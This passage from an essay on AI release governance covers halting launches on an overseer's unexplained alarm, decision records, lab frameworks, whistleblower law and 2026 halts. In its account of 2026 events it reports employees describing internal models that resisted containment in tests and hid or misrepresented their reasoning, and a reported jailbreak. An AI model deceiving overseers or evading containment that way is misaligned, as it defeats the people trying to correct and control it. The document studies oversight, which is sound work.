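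This reply fails when the overseer has no track record, because the decision then depends on the manager's opinion of the overseer, which nobody else can check. The untested tester described earlier may be as good as the one in the example or may raise alarms at random. If the manager thinks the two are equally likely, the chance of a severe fault after an alarm is 3.4 per cent, just above the 3.3 per cent threshold for choosing a three-day halt over an ordinary release. If the manager thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the tester is good, the figure is 2.9 per cent and the release goes ahead.

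If the overseer was never tested, the organisation has to answer for that failure. The manager can still defend a short halt if the organisation decided in advance how long to stop for an untested overseer's alarm, because the manager is then applying a rule that others can criticise. The manager is in much the same position if the overseer has been tested only on detecting flattery and the feared fault is concealment.

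The reply is also weak when the decision-maker is the one who feels uneasy. A chief executive who halts a launch on a bad feeling is both raising the alarm and judging it, and probably has no tested record as an overseer. Someone else could make the decision, or a second overseer who hasn't heard about the alarm could review the release.

Even when the tester has a good record, the delayed team does not learn what is wrong with its system. Most halted teams have built a system with no severe fault, and they bear the burden of a policy that is worthwhile on average. A company can make this fairer by not counting the delay against the team's targets or pay, which would also give the team less reason to resent the tester.

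### What halt and override records should contain

Companies often treat going ahead as the default and require justification only for stopping, as the Challenger engineers found. A company can avoid this imbalance by requiring the decision-maker to sign a record of the decision, whether to stop or to go ahead, before anyone knows the outcome.

In the worked example, the manager has to write both records, the first when the halt begins and the second when the search has found nothing and the release goes ahead despite the overseer's continuing unease.

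| Entry | Halt record | Override record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Delay the launch for three days | Launch with closer monitoring |
| Decision-maker | A named manager | A named manager |
| Chance of a severe fault | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| Grounds | A tested likelihood ratio of 6, a 1% base rate and a possible loss of $300 million | A search that would find 60% of severe faults found none |
| Overseer's view | Uneasy, with no reason to give | Still uneasy |
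| Weakest assumption | Real faults resemble the planted ones | The search works equally well on unfamiliar faults |
| What would change the decision | The search finds a fault, or the three days end | A second, independent overseer raises an alarm, or monitoring finds a fault |

The overseer should write the entry about their own view, so that a manager can't record "still uneasy" as "satisfied". The entry on what would change the decision stops the override from becoming permanent by default. For example, if an independent overseer with the same error rates later raised an alarm, the chance of a severe fault would rise from 2.4 to about 13 per cent.

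A manager who relies on someone else's judgment also has to state the grounds for that trust, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues require for warranted deference.

Reviewers should judge the decision by what the manager knew at the time. They can learn little from the outcome of a single override, and not much from the outcomes of several. Even if 20 overrides like this one were all sound decisions, there would be a 38 per cent chance of at least one faulty release. Three or more faulty releases would be a serious warning, because sound decisions would produce that result only about 1 per cent of the time. But a company with only a few major releases a year would need decades to collect 20 alarms. When the overseers are human, reviewers will usually have to rely on the written record alone.

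Written records carry a legal risk that may discourage people from keeping them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obey AI regulations. Under that standard, an override record could help a careful company defend itself, but it would also give a claimant proof that a careless company had been warned. A company that fears creating such proof may tell testers to raise concerns only in conversation. This is one reason to log every review automatically instead of letting managers choose which alarms to write down.

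### Who can stop a release at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. When OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, it confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

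The framework relies mainly on evidence of what a model can do. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. The "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. A tester's unexplained unease doesn't place a model at either threshold, so it would have to influence the advisory group or the leadership in some other way. OpenAI's separate promise after the GPT-4o episode, to block launches on qualitative signals, suits such an alarm better. The framework's summary of who decides includes no step for recording a tester's dissent, although a summary might leave that out.

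Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment or further development. The policy's governance rules don't cover disagreements between the two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

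They base their decision on a Risk Report, which covers test results, safeguards and anything else relevant to the analysis. That last category is broad enough to include an unexplained alarm from an overseer with a track record. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release, and adds a separate analysis only for some models, such as those it judges significantly more capable than their predecessors. A tester's unease about a minor update might therefore not fit into any report.

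Anthropic's rules on dissent are more detailed. Staff comments on the draft report go to the two decision-makers before the decision and to the board and the Trust afterwards. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. The company must investigate and document these reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter, whether or not the reports prove correct. Someone who has only a bad feeling about a model has no breach to report and would do better to comment on the draft, even though the company mainly asks for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the analysis.

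Anthropic can also halt without meeting any standard of evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced this approach, on the grounds that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. Its executives may therefore act on an unexplained alarm, but this freedom does not oblige them to.

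According to Google (2026), a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind. A council of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board complements the forum. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the company's rules on severe risks. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before broad deployment. A tester's alarm could enter that safety case as a defeater. Google's brief description of the forum covers approval but not what happens after an objection. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the framework's section on governance thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

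All three companies therefore leave the decision to senior insiders, who may also have commercial reasons to launch. That makes a signed override record more important, because it may be the only way a board learns that a tester was uneasy.

### Whistleblower law and workers who cannot give grounds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bars developers from silencing or retaliating against some workers who report dangers from advanced AI. The protection applies only to an employee with "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

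The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also commit one of several listed acts, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

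A worker who can say only that something is wrong would probably not meet this standard, because the danger must be "specific" and on the list of harms, and general unease doesn't identify a danger. This requirement resembles the "specific and articulable facts" that *Terry v. State of Ohio* demanded of police officers. The low probability of danger is less of an obstacle, since the law concerns risks and does not require the worker to prove that harm will follow. An overseer with a tested record also has a cause for belief that others can examine.

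A partly explained alarm has a better chance of legal protection. Suppose a tester says, "I think this model could run a cyberattack on its own and is hiding it from us, but I can't tell you why." The tester has named a listed danger, and if they had also caught most of the planted faults involving concealed abilities, that record might count as reasonable cause. A company that tests its overseers may therefore strengthen their legal protection as well as improve its own decisions.

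A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) describes the standard as reasonable cause to believe that information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation. It leaves out the words "specific and substantial", which are the most likely to exclude an unexplained alarm, so an employee who relied on the summary could overestimate the protection.

Outside testers have even less protection. Companies often hire contractors to test models before release, but a California State Assembly analysis lists removing contractors from the whistleblower provisions among the changes to the bill.

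The second ground, a violation of the act, offers a way around the problem. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company's framework promised to investigate every unexplained alarm, a tester whose alarm was ignored could report the broken promise. The report would concern a specific event with a date and witnesses, so the tester would not have to explain the unease. Until companies make such promises, they would have to protect honest but unexplained alarms through their own employment rules. Anthropic already goes beyond the law in one respect by promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and it does not limit this promise to specific dangers.

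New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are less directly relevant. From January 2027, the New York act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A tester's alarm would not normally count as an incident, because nothing has happened yet. The Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a company had a written rule on alarms, an auditor could check whether the company had followed it.

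### Halts and warnings in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, restricting two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls the step unprecedented. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply, Fortune (2026) reports.

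The public learned little about the reasons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter, and that Anthropic said it cited national security concerns. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026), from The Standing, a less established source, gives the most specific account. It reports that the government believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, but that the letter gave no details.

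If that is right, the government had a reason for the order but withheld the evidence, so the order was not an unexplained alarm. A reviewer with the necessary clearance could have examined that evidence. Secrecy would also let an official who had only a suspicion claim to have secret evidence, but the reviewer could at least check whether it existed.

Other government agencies were the most obvious reviewers of Commerce's order, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July after the department lifted the restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The order had a named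 signatory and a clear scope, but the public record does not show why Commerce issued it or lifted it. By contrast, when the US Food and Drug Administration suspends a drug trial, it must give the company a written explanation within 30 days.

Anthropic's own halt in November was more open. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said the delay did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

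Anthropic took this precaution for general reasons, not in response to an unexplained alarm. Nobody had to show that the new model was dangerous, because Anthropic was delaying its own work to finish its preparations. But general reasons make it hard to judge whether a halt has succeeded. Lotz reports a minimum length and two aims for the halt, but no test for when security and alignment are good enough.

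The benefit of the delay is also in dispute. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. The two are measuring different things, since a delay could give Anthropic time to protect this model even if it did little to slow the field.

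After earlier training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A halt rule written in advance would partly answer this criticism, because outsiders could compare what a company did with what it had said it would.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

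These employees gave reasons. They said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading versions of it. Readers don't have the sources' names or the test results, so they can't check the sources' past accuracy or the evidence. Readers also don't know how many employees "many" means, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than others. The two boards can judge the alarm much better, because they can ask for the test results and survey the staff.

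Both companies responded in general terms. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. A halt that covers only public release would leave the company's own staff and systems exposed to the model.

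### Evaluators inside companies and government power to block training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back "when something looks wrong". It proposes a law that would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and check that they worked as described. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

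An embedded evaluator could make a good overseer. They would see a model often enough to notice when something had changed, and their promotion would not depend on the team that wanted to launch it, which would protect them from pressure. They would still need the same testing as any other overseer, because they could still be wrong.

Amodei would also let the government block both public releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. Officials would have to follow a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", as Lifland quotes the proposal. After the June order, Anthropic had similarly called for a legal process "grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). An unexplained alarm alone would probably not satisfy such a process. An official could reasonably respond to one by demanding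 access or ordering a short inspection, and the findings could then justify a longer block.

Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still supports the power, arguing that companies are even less likely than governments to weigh the public's interest accurately. That seems right about the incentives, though the June order shows that a government can be just as reluctant to explain itself.

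David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and modify.

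Sacks's point about fixed costs also applies to tests of overseers. The 80 trial reviews in the worked example take one person four working weeks, whether the company earns $1 million a year or $10 billion. A legal duty to run these tests would therefore burden the smallest firms most. Lawmakers could exempt them by setting a revenue threshold, as New York has done, although a small firm's model might still be dangerous. The objection is weaker against embedded evaluators and a power to block training, as long as these apply only to the few companies that train the most capable models.

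Under its other voluntary measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models. If an overseer becomes uneasy during those two weeks, investigators can search for three days without delaying that research. The halt then does almost no harm, so even a very small probability of danger is enough to justify it. The wait does not apply to a public launch, but a company could schedule a similar gap before launch and use it to investigate alarms too weak to justify an unplanned delay.
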